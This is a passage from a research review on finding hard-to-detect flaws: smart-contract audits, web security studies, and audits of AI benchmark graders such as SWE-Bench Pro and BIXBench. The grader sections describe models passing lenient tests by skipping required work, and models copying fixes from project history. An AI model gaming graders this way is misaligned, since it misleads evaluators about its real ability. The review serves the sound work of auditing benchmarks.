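| Running the contract against written rules | 91 (37%) | 17 (63%) |
| Either | About 126 (51%) | 21 (78%) |
| Neither | About 120 (49%) | 6 (22%) |

Groce and colleagues call these figures optimistic because they hold only if a user thinks of the right rules, writes them correctly and tolerates false alarms. A separate team classified public audits from two other firms, ChainSecurity and ConsenSys Diligence, and got 51% and 52% for either method, so the result probably does not depend on one firm's habits.

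Only three of the 246 findings carry the label "logic", which the researchers reserve for contracts that work as intended but whose intended behavior is wrong. The largest category, at 36% of findings, is missing or faulty input checks. The researchers write that in many of those cases, the consequences don't look like a problem to anyone who doesn't understand the contract's purpose. By OWASP's rule of thumb, some of those cases are therefore business-logic flaws too.

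A smart contract often cancels the whole transaction when it receives bad input, and the programmer may have intended this. A fuzzer can detect the cancellation, but not whether the contract should have accepted the input.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues estimated how many exploitable smart-contract bugs the tools available in 2022 could not detect. They took 341 serious bugs from audit contests, in which outsiders compete to find flaws before a contract goes live, and 44 from real attacks and bug bounties. They compared these bugs with the published abilities of 37 tools and ran two of the tools as a check. By their count, the tools could not detect 271 of the contest bugs and 35 of the others, or 79.5% of each group. Thirty-five of the 37 tools relied either on simple rules that apply to any contract or on rules that a person had to write.

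### Ten tokens for nothing

One case in the paper involves a project called Redacted Cartel, whose contract recorded how many of one user's tokens another user could spend. When someone moved another user's tokens, the contract should have reduced that person's allowance, but it calculated the new allowance from the recipient's instead. Suppose Alice lets Bob spend 10 of her tokens and Eve has no permission to spend any. If Eve transfers zero tokens from Alice to Bob, the contract sets Eve's allowance to 10, and she can then take 10 of Alice's tokens.

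1. Eve asks to move 0 tokens from Alice to Bob.
2. The contract checks that Eve's allowance is at least 0, which it is.
3. It sets Eve's allowance to Bob's allowance minus 0, which is 10.
4. Eve can now move 10 of Alice's tokens to herself.

As with the coupon, no request is malformed and nothing crashes. Human auditors and automated tools both missed the bug through several rounds of auditing, until a hacker reported it and received $560,000.

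Whether a tool could have found this bug depends on what the user may tell the tool. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use the bug as an example of one that takes knowledge of the application to find. However, the contract followed a public token standard, and Groce and colleagues count tests of that standard among off-the-shelf checks. A test that nobody gains an allowance without the owner's approval would probably have caught the bug. The two studies estimate the share of bugs out of tools' reach at 79.5% and about 49%. Much of that gap may arise because the first figure mainly describes tools as people had built them, while the second allows for a skilled user who writes extra rules. The samples also differ.

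### Tools against real attacks

In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) ran five automatic tools on the contracts behind 127 real attacks, which had cost victims $2.3 billion. The tools could have prevented 11 of the attacks, worth $149 million. All 11 were cases of reentrancy, in which a contract calls an outside program before finishing its own bookkeeping and the outside program calls back in. The dataset contains 13 reentrancy attacks, so the tools did well on the one class they could detect, which has the same pattern in every contract.

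Most of the other attacks, 95 in all, involved kinds of flaw that none of the five tools looks for. The most common kind was missing logic or a missing sanity check, with 42 attacks, followed by manipulation of the price data that a contract relies on, with 29.

Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that tools that need a person to supply rules might have stopped another 47 attacks. That would bring the total to 58, or 46%, close to the 51% that Groce and colleagues estimate for audit findings. In both datasets, tools seem to miss around half of the flaws even when a skilled person helps them.

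The 11 attacks probably understate how useful the tools are. If a developer ran a tool before release and fixed the flaws it found, those flaws led to no attacks and never entered the dataset. The same bias applies to human auditors, whose successes are also missing from a list of thefts. The audit findings have the opposite bias because they include only flaws that auditors noticed. Groce and colleagues expect fuzzers to find bugs that people reading the code had missed.

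### Learning the rules by watching customers

A scanner that lacks the shop's rules might infer them from how customers normally behave. Pellegrino and Balzarotti tested such a tool on seven widely used shopping applications.

1. It reads recordings of ordinary purchases, six for each application.
2. It builds a map of the pages and of the values that pass between them.
3. It marks patterns that might be rules, such as an action that no customer repeated, steps that always came in the same order, or a page that every customer visited.
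4. It writes tests that break each pattern by repeating an action, skipping a step, going back in the middle of a sequence, or swapping in a value from another customer's session.
5. It runs the tests and checks whether the shop still confirmed the order when it should not have.

The first four steps need no knowledge of shops, but the last one does. Pellegrino and Balzarotti found that without such knowledge the tool could say only whether a test had run. They therefore wrote a rule by hand:

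order placed at S ⇒ O(U paid the price of I to S ∧ O(U agreed to buy I from S))

S is the store, U is the user, I is the item, and O means "at some earlier time". In words, if a store confirms an order, the user must already have paid that store the right price for an item they had agreed to buy.

The tool generated 3,145 tests, and 909 of them broke the rule. The researchers inspected the merchant's balance sheet and list of orders by hand to find out which of these mattered. In 849 cases (93.4%), the shop had displayed a false confirmation but its records were correct. The other 60 came from ten previously unknown flaws, five of which let a customer pay less or nothing.

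One of the five flaws resembles the coupon flaw. In two of the applications, a customer could buy something cheap, save the web address PayPal used to send them back to the shop, fill a new basket with expensive goods, and open the saved address again. The shop marked the second order as paid, and this kept working until PayPal's confirmation expired.

OWASP's claim that nobody can automate this search was therefore too strong even for the tools of 2014. However, the tool would probably miss the coupon flaw. If one recorded customer had used SAVE20, the tool would have generated a test that applies the code twice. But the shop would then ask for $60 and the customer would pay it, so the test would satisfy the hand-written rule, which compares the payment with the price the shop states. Pellegrino and Balzarotti acknowledge a related limit, that their rule cannot check whether a payment equals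 the sum of the items in the basket.

### Rules written by people

To catch the coupon, someone has to write down the rule it breaks. For each code c in an order:

total discount from c ≤ value of c

After the second use, the $40 discount exceeds the $20 value, so the rule fails. Testers call such a rule an invariant because it should hold whatever a user does. Once a person writes this one-line invariant, even a crude fuzzer would find the flaw as soon as it happened to repeat a request.

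Groce and colleagues observe that specifying how a contract should handle errors generally takes the same understanding as writing the code correctly. They also note that working out what should always be true of a contract is often enough to alert a person to a flaw before any tool has run. If the owner is mistaken about what should be true, they think having a second expert read the contract may be the only plausible way to find out.

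Some invariants apply to many programs, so a person doesn't have to write them for each one. The tool Vultron checks that the total balance of an asset across all parties stays the same. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, many modern financial contracts legitimately break this rule. For example, a lending service handles several assets at once, so the total of any one of them naturally changes.

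The bugs that tools missed fall into seven types. Five have clear symptoms that researchers could perhaps turn into general checks. The other two, which make up 40% of the missed bugs, consist of bugs that are each specific to a single project and have no general check. These two types account for roughly a third of all the exploitable bugs in the sample, which is a better estimate of what scanners can't find in principle than the 79.5% they couldn't find at the time.

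### Borrowing the auditors' knowledge

More recent tools try to build in what auditors have learned. *Detecting Buggy Contracts via Smart Testing* (2024) introduced SmartSys and tested it on 72 confirmed bugs in 60 contracts. Earlier tools in the comparison missed many bugs that appear only when someone calls a contract's functions in a certain order, because those tools did not analyze the logic of a transaction. SmartSys found more than 80% of the bugs in the most commonly exploited categories.

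The fuzzer FAuditor uses auditors' knowledge to look for flaws that cost money. *Capturing Monetarily Exploitable Vulnerability in Smart Contracts via Auditor Knowledge-Learning Fuzzing* (2026) reports that FAuditor found 220 previously unreported flaws in 23 applications and 15,132 individual contracts. The best rival fuzzer detected 40 of them. The rivals detected none of the seven flawed contracts in the 23 applications.

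These results are impressive but hard to convert into a rate. The count includes only flaws that FAuditor found, so it omits any that a rival found and FAuditor missed. At the time of submission, the contracts' owners had confirmed 12 of the 220 reports. The rest may be real, since the researchers could not find some of the owners, but 12 confirmations don't show how many of the reports are false alarms.

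In the survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, auditors said they prefer tools with few false alarms because they have to sort through the reports. Just over half found security tools helpful in an audit, and 38% did not.

Language models might supply missing rules with less effort, since their training data describes many shops and they could guess that a coupon should work only once. The Veritas auditor's report on the ETL grader suggests they can do this for graders, though a second model rejected most of that auditor's reports. A model's guess at a rule is a good reason to ask the owner, who may allow customers to use the coupon twice.

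A narrower claim than OWASP's is therefore safer. A tool can report a business-logic flaw if the rule it breaks is common to many programs, visible in how people normally use the program, or written down by someone who knows it. If the rule is none of these, the tool cannot confirm a breach, however many inputs it tries.

### Where graders resemble shops

A specification gap in a grader matches the coupon flaw closely.

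| | Shop with the coupon flaw | ETL grader |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Valid requests | A pipeline that runs and produces the right five counts |
| Behaviour | Runs as coded, reports success | Runs as coded, gives full marks |
| Missing rule | One use of a coupon for each customer | Each transaction belongs to the right customer |
| Who gains | A customer who pays too little | A model that skips the laborious part |
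| Who can state the rule | The shop's owner | The task's author, or someone who uses such databases |

The explanations for the scanners' silence carry over too, and a written rule would make the flaw easy to find in both cases.

The first difference is in the records an investigator can consult. Pellegrino and Balzarotti could separate 60 real vulnerabilities from 849 harmless errors because the merchant's balance sheet recorded what customers had paid, independently of what the shop's pages displayed. Most graders have no comparable independent record. A customer who gets a coat without paying has plainly done something wrong, but an auditor cannot infer the same from an agent's full marks, because the agent may have solved the task.

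### When nobody can be asked

The comparison is weakest in the last row of the table. OWASP advises testers to ask the business whether the application should allow a particular operation, to have the client walk them through it, and to stay in direct contact with the developers if possible. This works because a shop has an owner who loses money when a rule fails, and who can usually say what the rule was even if nobody wrote it down.

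Many graders have no one available to explain what they were meant to check. The developers whose tests grade SWE-bench patches had no part in building the benchmark. A company that buys training tasks may not be able to reach the people who wrote them, which leaves its reviewers with only the files. If the instruction omits a requirement, the grader may be the only written statement of what counts as success. An auditor who finds that the grader doesn't check customer links then can't tell whether the author forgot them or didn't care about them.

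Nearly a third of the access-control findings that Groce and colleagues studied concerned contracts that were too restrictive, the equivalent of a grader that fails correct answers. A customer whose valid coupon fails will usually write to the shop, but when a grader fails a correct answer, the only trace is a zero in a log, and someone has to read the transcript to find the mistake.

Handwritten rules also get less reuse in a benchmark than in a shop. A shop has one set of rules and runs for years, so an afternoon spent writing invariants protects every later sale. A benchmark may have hundreds of tasks, each with its own requirements. And once someone has written a machine-testable rule that every transaction must belong to the right customer, they can add it directly to the grader and don't need a fuzzer to find the gap.

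## Security studies that compare manual review, static analysis and fuzzing

The smart-contract studies tested whether tools could have found known flaws. A more direct test is to run several methods on the same software and compare the results. Four studies did this for web applications, medical record systems, and C and C++ programs. None of them ran all three of manual code reading, static analysis and fuzzing, so a three-way comparison has to combine results from different studies.

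Two of the studies used penetration testing instead of code reading. A tester attacks the running application as an intruder would, either exploring freely or following a written list of tests. A scanner automates the attack by sending malformed requests and examining the replies, without seeing the code. Some researchers also call this kind of scanning fuzzing.

### The software and the people

Austin (2011), in *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, tried four ways of finding security flaws in Tolven eCHR and OpenEMR, two patient record systems with about 744,000 lines of code between them. He and his colleagues explored both systems by hand, ran one scanner and one static analyser, and sorted the tools' alerts into real flaws and false alarms. The fourth method was testing from a written list, for which he used the results of Smith and Williams, who had run 137 tests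 on each system. He and Williams also published the comparison as *One Technique is Not Enough*.

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), Finifter and Wagner studied nine versions of one small website, each built by a professional team in a programming contest with a 30-hour limit. The site let people take a personality test and look for others they might like. Finifter read the code of all nine versions, about 21,000 lines, and confirmed each suspected flaw by writing a working attack. Finifter and Wagner then ran a scanner on the same sites.

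In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) repeated Austin's design on OpenMRS, a medical record system with almost four million lines of code. Five researchers ran the tools and checked the results. Sixty-three graduate students in a software security course did some or all of the manual testing. Most had little security experience, and their median time in industry was one year.

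*A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) compares 13 fuzzers with five static analysers. It uses seven open-source programs from the Magma benchmark, whose makers put 112 publicly known bugs back into the code. Most of these bugs are memory errors, which can let an attacker read or overwrite data that the program should protect. Nobody searched the programs by hand, but two researchers checked whether the analysers' alerts described the bugs.

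### How many flaws each method found

The three medical record systems allow the most direct comparison. The numbers in brackets count the flaws that Elder and colleagues classed as more severe.

| Method | Tolven eCHR | OpenEMR | OpenMRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring by hand | 0 | 12 | 185 (165) |
| Written list of tests | 37 | 63 | 37 (32) |
| Scanner | 22 | 710 | 23 (17) |
| Static analysis | 50 | 1,321 | 823 (142) |

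Static analysis found the most flaws in each of the three systems, but exploring by hand found more of the severe ones on OpenMRS. Exploring by hand also did far better on OpenMRS than on the two older systems, probably because many more people took part. The 63 students each had three hours on OpenMRS, while Austin's team spent 15 hours on Tolven eCHR and 30 on OpenEMR.

The totals also depend on what counts as one flaw. Of the 1,321 flaws that static analysis found in OpenEMR, 984 were SQL injections, which let user input run as a database command. OpenEMR sends its database queries through one custom function that checks input poorly, so someone could reasonably count these as one flaw that can be exploited in 984 places. Elder and colleagues merged duplicates more aggressively, reducing 787 correct alerts from two scanners to 23 flaws.

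Auditors of graders must also choose whether to count affected tasks or causes, because a fault in a shared program can affect every task in a benchmark. Counting tasks can give that fault hundreds of times the weight of a gap in one task's tests, while counting causes gives the two equal weight.

### How little the methods overlap

Static analysis found 1,371 individual flaws across the two systems. Austin found that exploring by hand had also caught five of them, the scanner five and the written tests six. The scanner and the static analyser both reported many SQL injections in OpenEMR, but never the same one, and often not in the same file. Austin matched flaws by their location in the code, so the counts may miss some overlap in the underlying causes. The two manual methods overlapped more, since the written tests caught everything in OpenEMR that exploring had caught.

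*A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013) extended the study to a third medical system, PatientOS, and again found that the methods mostly identified different flaws. Elder and colleagues also report that each of their four methods found flaws that the other three missed.

Finifter and Wagner found 91 flaws. The reviewer found 71 and the scanner found 39, including 19 that both found. But 18 of those 19 were in a single version of the website, which had no protection against cross-site scripting, a type of attack that makes a visitor's browser run an attacker's code.

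| Found by | All nine versions | Without the most flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only | 52 | 40 |
| Scanner only | 20 | 17 |
| Both | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 91 | 58 |

An auditor might hope to use the overlap to estimate how many flaws both methods missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in this way, by catching fish twice and seeing how many appear in both catches:

N ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

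One way to estimate the total number of flaws is to multiply the numbers that each method found and divide by the number that both found. For all nine websites, this gives 71 × 39 / 19, or about 146 flaws. Without the website that had the most flaws, it gives 41 × 18 / 1, or 738 flaws in eight small websites, which is hard to believe. The formula assumes that the two methods find flaws independently. If each method is suited to different flaws, the estimate is too high. The same calculation would be no more reliable for flaws that a person and a model found in a set of graders.

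Fuzzers and static analysers also found few of the same bugs. Hassler and colleagues first matched alerts to bugs automatically, accepting an alert if it was in the right function and named a similar type of flaw. They then checked the matches by hand.

| Found by | Bugs, automatic matching | Bugs, after the manual check |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers only | 33 | 41 |
| Static analysers only | 30 | 10 |
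| Both | 10 | 2 |
| Neither | 39 | 59 |

Together, the 13 fuzzers found 43 of the 112 bugs. The static analysers seemed to find 40, but a manual check confirmed only 12. All the tools combined missed more than half of the bugs.

Running more fuzzers added little. The best one, AFL++, found 37 of the 43 bugs on its own, and about a quarter of the 43 were found by all 13 fuzzers. Hassler and colleagues expected this, because most modern fuzzers descend from the same program. The static analysers were less alike, though CodeQL alone found most of the bugs that the group found. Adding a different method probably helps more than adding another tool that uses the same one.

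### Which flaws only one method found

Written tests exposed 100 failures in Austin's two systems. Of these, 66 were missing audit records, where the software let a user do something with patient data but kept no adequate log of it. Neither static analysis nor manual exploration found any of the 66. Smith and Williams had derived their tests from the sentences of a requirements document, so the tests checked for behaviour that ought to exist. For OpenMRS, Elder and colleagues built their tests from a public security standard. These tests found flaws in all nine of the risk categories considered, while each of the other methods found flaws in seven.

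Finifter read the code and found most of the authorisation flaws, which let people see or do things they should not. He also found all 16 cases where a whole website lacked some protection, such as safe password storage. The scanner found none of those 16, and a scanner cannot detect how a site stores passwords. The authorisation flaws are closer to business logic, because somebody has to decide who may see what. Finifter and Wagner knew of no framework that prevents them automatically.

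The scanner found more SQL injections and more reflected cross-site scripting, where the site immediately sends an attacker's input back in its reply. Both flaws produce a visible sign that a tool can check. The SQL injection comparison is weak, though, because the nine websites had only four in total.

**Fuzzing and static analysis.** Fuzzers were best at finding memory errors that appear when a program runs. They cannot find a bug in code they never reach, and six of the 12 confirmed findings from static analysis were in such code. In another four cases the fuzzers ran the faulty code without triggering the fault. One bug in the PHP programming language existed only on 32-bit machines, so fuzzing on 64-bit machines could not have triggered it. A static analyser doesn't run the program, so it can sometimes avoid these limits. Its rules can also describe faults that never cause a crash.

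The studies cover web applications and C programs separately, so they don't show how a fuzzer would have done on the web applications. The 112 bugs are also a biased sample because they include only flaws that people had already found by some method.

### False alarms and disagreements about them

In the earlier studies, most of the security alerts from static analysis were false alarms. The false-alarm rate was 98% for Tolven eCHR, 74% for OpenEMR and, according to figures that Elder and colleagues reproduce, 92% for PatientOS. For OpenMRS, only 20 of 962 alerts (2%) were wrong.

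Better tools may explain part of this improvement, but 681 of the 823 flaws that static analysis found in OpenMRS were minor. Hermann and colleagues surveyed 347 evaluations of static analysers and report that the flaws these tools detect are rarely exploitable. They also criticise the evaluations for using custom benchmarks too small for a robust assessment.

False alarms remained a problem on C programs. The five analysers produced about 44,000 alerts for 112 known bugs. Hassler and colleagues manually checked the 424 alerts in functions that the known bugs affected, and only 35 described the bug. Some of the others may have described other real bugs, so this doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. Some of the 35 were right partly by luck. For example, Flawfinder warns about every use of a certain copying function, and one of those warnings happened to be where the bug was.

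Scanners' false alarm rates varied just as much. Of the two scanners that Elder and colleagues used, one had 28 false alarms among 550 alerts and the other had 2,597 among 2,862. One type of alert, for access to files outside the permitted folder, accounted for 2,484 of the second scanner's false alarms.

Fuzzers generally don't raise false alarms, because a crash is evidence of a bug. Someone still has to find what caused the crash and recognise when several crashes have the same cause.

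People don't always agree on which alerts are real, and measuring their agreement can be misleading. On OpenMRS, two researchers judged 693 alerts from a static analyser called SonarQube. One accepted them all, and the other rejected 12. The usual measure is Cohen's κ, which the Veritas study also used:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

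The researchers agreed on 681 of the 693 alerts, or 98.3%. The agreement expected by chance is also 98.3%, because someone who accepts every alert will agree with the second researcher that often regardless of the evidence. So κ is 0, the same as for guessing. An audit of graders with few real flaws, or few false alarms, could get a similarly low κ even if its reviewers were careful. But the result doesn't show that the researchers were careful, since accepting every alert takes no effort.

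### How much depends on the reviewer

Finifter missed 20 flaws that the scanner found. For eight of them, he had caught a similar flaw in the same website, so he knew what to look for but overlooked it. Another eight were in the frameworks, the ready-made components that the teams had built on, and he had not reviewed that code. For the last four, he found no similar flaw in the same website and may not have known how to recognise them. A more experienced reviewer would probably help only with these four.

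The reviewer read between 302 and 1,605 lines an hour. Slower reviews did not find noticeably more flaws, but nine reviews by one person are too few to rule out an effect, and they cannot show how much reviewers differ.

The other studies contain some evidence of such differences. Austin's team explored Tolven eCHR for 15 hours and found no flaws. Two students who analysed it for a class, combining tools with manual testing, later found several flaws that none of Austin's four methods had caught. One allowed cross-site scripting in five input fields. Austin attributes the difference partly to creativity and partly to the number of people, since a group can exchange ideas.

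The students who explored OpenMRS submitted 484 reports of flaws. The researchers removed duplicates and reports they could not reproduce, which left 185 distinct flaws. That total came from a large group, and no single student could have found close to that many in three hours, so it does not indicate how many flaws one reviewer would find.

Expert bug hunters work differently from a class following an assignment. Elder and colleagues cite research by Votipka and colleagues (2018), who found that experts learn how a system works before they start exploring it. Experts are also less likely than developers to use static analysers. The equivalent first step in reviewing a grader is to learn what the task is for and how someone would use its result.

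Teams can also use automation to decide where people should spend that time. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* reports evidence that a breadth-first approach makes teams with mixed skills more effective. People do just enough work on each target for automated tools to run, and study a target in depth only later. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks is a natural candidate for this approach, because the same set-up often runs all its graders.

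### What a flaw costs

The ranking of methods by flaws found per hour of work changes from study to study, so this measure is a less reliable basis for choosing a method than it looks. The first two columns below are calculated from Austin's counts and hours, and the third contains averages that student teams reported themselves.

| Method | Tolven eCHR | OpenEMR | OpenMRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring by hand | 0 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
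| Written list of tests | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Scanner | 22 | 71 | 0.6 |
| Static analysis | 2.8 | 33 | 1.2 |

The scanner was the fastest method in 2011 and tied for slowest in 2022. *An Empirical Case Study to Compare the Effectiveness and Efficiency* (Metro, 2020), a thesis from the same university, also found the scanner fastest, so the year alone doesn't explain the reversal. Austin counted only the time spent reviewing alerts and counted each vulnerable place separately, which favours a scanner on software that repeats the same mistake in many places. The OpenMRS students had to sort through many false alarms.

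The figure of 2.2 for exploring by hand also counts some flaws more than once, because different students reported the same flaws and each team's rate includes them. If all 63 students used their full three hours, they spent 189 hours finding 185 distinct flaws, or about one an hour. Adding more people to a manual review therefore brings diminishing returns.

The number of flaws written tests find per hour depends on how often the tests are reused. Smith and Williams spent 60 hours developing their method and writing the list, then six to eight hours running it on each system. Austin counts the full 60 hours for each system. If those hours are counted only once, the tests found 100 flaws in about 74 hours, or 1.4 an hour, and a third system would take only about seven more hours.

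Finifter found 71 flaws in 26 hours of review, or 2.7 an hour. In an experiment by Scandariato and colleagues (2013), nine people looked for flaws with static analysers and with scanners. According to Elder and colleagues, the participants worked more efficiently with static analysers but had more fun with scanners.

Computing costs far less than people's time. Hassler and colleagues estimate that electricity cost 58.5 cents for each bug that AFL++ found and 0.4 cents for each that CodeQL found. These figures leave out the time and project knowledge needed to prepare a program for fuzzing. The CodeQL figure also uses an automatic count of 31 bugs, which the manual check cut to 8. Each of the two researchers took about 20 hours to check 424 alerts. At that pace, one person would need about 2,100 hours, roughly a working year, to check all 44,000.

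The rates don't measure how much each flaw matters. A method that finds one way to read every patient's record may be more useful than one that finds 50 missing settings.

### What carries over to graders

The finding most likely to carry over to graders is that tests written from requirements catch missing behaviour. A grader that lacks a check has the same kind of flaw as Austin's two systems, which lacked audit records.

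The small overlap between methods should also hold for graders, because in any program fuzzing finds faults that cause crashes, static analysis finds faults that match written rules, and manual review finds faults that a reader recognizes from knowing the program's purpose. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold, since they come from a handful of systems, mostly medical ones, and depend on how the researchers counted.

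Reading all the code by hand is more practical for graders than for most software. Elder and colleagues call it infeasible for a system as large as OpenMRS. The 82 graders that Zhang and colleagues audited total about 43,000 lines, or roughly 520 each. At Finifter's average speed of about 810 lines an hour, reading one grader would take about 39 minutes. That is within the 20 to 40 minutes that Bhatia and colleagues needed for each SWE-Gym task, although reviewing a task also means reading its instruction and reference solution.

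Fuzzers raise almost no false alarms in security testing because they rely on crashes. Fuzzing a grader loses this advantage because graders rarely fail by corrupting memory. An altered answer that unexpectedly passes is often legitimate, as on Terminal-Bench, so someone has to separate real flaws from false alarms, as with static analysis in security.

Static analysis should work best on the code around a grader. Existing rules already cover well-known weaknesses such as running an agent's text as code, and the same rule can check every task. Such rules are poorly suited to finding missing checks, as BenchJack's developers noted of logic errors in general.

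All four studies also compare people only with scanners, fuzzers and rule-based analysers. None tests the most relevant kind of tool, a language model that reads the code and the requirements together. Finifter's advantage over the scanner came from reading the code with the specification in mind, which models can now attempt. The studies are therefore good evidence that reading finds flaws that automated attacks miss, but they don't show that the reader has to be human.

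The four studies also cover only half of the problem with graders. A security flaw lets somebody do something they shouldn't, so its nearest equivalent is a grader that accepts wrong answers. None of the studies counted the legitimate requests that the software refused, so evidence about which method best finds graders that reject correct answers has to come from audits of graders themselves.

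## Audits in which people and machines examined the same tasks

In 2026 several teams had people and models examine the same graders, or checked a model's findings against repairs people had made. The largest of these audits covers SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026.

### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

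SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks taken from the history of real software projects. The best models' pass rate on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit with one filter and two parallel reviews.

1. An automated filter read each task's instruction and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
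2. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests, search the project's code and study how earlier attempts had failed. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final judgment.
3. Five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They first formed a view from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution, and only then looked at the filter's analysis. They escalated disagreements for further review.

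| | Agents, then a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined | 286 | 286 |
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Low-coverage tests as the main fault | 4.1% of all tasks, about 30 | 9.4% of all tasks, about 69 |

OpenAI puts most of the faults into four categories. Overly strict tests and underspecified prompts are what its SWE-bench Verified audit called narrow and wide tests, and both involve unstated assumptions. A misleading prompt points the model towards the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from Open Library in which the instruction asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instruction would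 fail.

### Where the engineers found more

Low-coverage tests are specification gaps, the kind of flaw that advocates of manual review say automated tools miss. The engineers named low-coverage tests as the main fault more than twice as often as the agents and their researcher did. This is the best direct evidence for the advocates' claim, since both reviews covered the same tasks.

The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI does not report that either review proved a gap by writing an incomplete fix and showing that it passed, as TestJack's witness tests do. The agents also studied how attempts had failed, which favours finding graders that are too strict, as it did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. An agent told to look for faults in passing answers might have narrowed the difference.

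Some of the 49 extra tasks in the engineers' total may be sound, because a solver could work out the missing details from neighbouring files. The agents searched the project's code partly to identify such cases, but OpenAI lists only the instruction, the tests and the reference solution as the engineers' starting material.

The figure of 200 is also a joint result, because a person made every final decision after reading the agents' summaries. A stricter researcher might have reached 249 from the same summaries. The engineers' labels are not purely human either, because the engineers could consult the filter's analysis before choosing a label.

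### What the figures leave open

Engineers saw only the tasks that the filter selected, so the audit cannot show how many flaws the filter missed in the other 445. OpenAI counted all 445 as sound when it estimated that about 30% of tasks are broken. Lenient graders are probably the most common flaw in those 445, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. TestJack refuted 29.2% of the passing answers it examined on this benchmark. No human checked those refutations, and they count answers rather than tasks, but they suggest that the 9.4% figure for lenient graders is too low.

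OpenAI writes that "not broken" was never the most common human label on a flagged task. This implies that the engineers called all 286 flagged tasks broken, but the published total is 249. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The other 37 may have fallen below some threshold of severity, or the five votes may have split between "not broken" and several kinds of fault.

OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgments overlapped with the categories chosen on the agent path in 74% of cases. The Decoder describes this as the two sides agreeing in 74% of cases, which could be misread as agreement about which tasks are broken. OpenAI does not publish that figure, but its totals limit the possible range. The two reviews called 200 and 249 of the 286 flagged tasks broken, so they must have agreed that at least 200 + 249 − 286 = 163 tasks were broken, and at most 200. Including the tasks that neither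 called broken, the reviews reached the same verdict on between 57% and 83% of the flagged tasks.

The best model's pass rate is higher than the share of tasks that the engineers considered sound. The model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or 587, but the engineers considered 249 tasks broken, which leaves only 482. Even if the model solved all 482, it also passed at least 105 of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests could account for about 69 of these. On the remaining 36 or more, the model passed despite a grader that the engineers thought unfair or a prompt that they thought misleading.

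A model that passes a task with a hidden requirement may have guessed the requirement, remembered the project's code, or copied the fix. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had taken the solution from the project's history. None of OpenAI's four categories covers that flaw.

### Five models and the experts on BIXBench

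BIXBench offers a cleaner comparison because the human findings came first. Domain experts re-reviewed 50 of its 205 bioinformatics tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues and ran BenchGuard on all 50 tasks. BenchGuard has a model compare a task's documents with one another. Tu and colleagues say the experts worked independently of BenchGuard. Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, employs several of the BenchGuard researchers.

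| Model | Issues matched exactly, of 24 | Findings on all 50 tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 66 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five together | 20 | 383 | $14.38 |

Another model judged whether a finding and an expert's revision described the same problem. The combined total of 20 is on the high side, since two alternative judges gave totals of 19 and 17, but the researchers checked its exact matches by hand and found none wrong. Including partial matches, the five models together reached 23.

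Of the 20 issues, 11 were found by at least three models, 15 by at least two, and the other five by only one model each. An auditor who kept only the issues that most models found would discard nine of the 20.

The method may not require five models. When Tu and colleagues gave it to coding agents that could explore the files themselves, Codex alone matched 20 issues and Claude Code alone matched 14. On ScienceAgentBench, Claude Code matched 10 and Codex matched 7, so neither agent is reliably better.

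Every model missed one issue, which was the ambiguous phrase "frequency ratio" in a question. The experts clarified that it meant the proportion of one particular strain. Adding summaries of agents' attempts to the models' prompts did not help them detect the ambiguity.

One instruction asked for all the genes whose activity differed significantly between groups, but the reference program dropped two samples, KL3 and WL3, before it looked for them. All five models reported this as a serious flaw, but the experts did not note it. Tu and colleagues suggest that the program's author had a sound methodological reason. That would explain why the author never mentioned the removal, but not why the experts who reviewed the task later didn't. They may have taken the removal for routine quality control, or may not have read the program closely. The flaw remains suspected, since nobody reports asking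 the author.

Experts can also add unnecessary requirements to a task. In one case, they told solvers to report a difference as a decimal rather than a percentage, although the grader already accepted both.

Of the 24 issues, 21 concern missing or ambiguous information in the question, and three are errors in the reference. None is a fault in the grader. The comparison is therefore good evidence that models can find unstated assumptions, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they can find missing checks.

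### Sorting 383 findings

The effort needed to find the 20 matches depends on how many reports someone has to read. The match counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the other rows come from the researchers' own sorting.

| What the finding turned out to be | Findings |
|---|---|
| Exact match with an expert's revision | 51 |
| Partial match | 60 |
| Generic complaint about scoring, with no harm shown | 112 |
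| Dispute over a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the environment already supplies | 44 |
| Valid clarification that would not change scores | 44 |
| Strong sign of a flaw that the experts had not listed | 24 |

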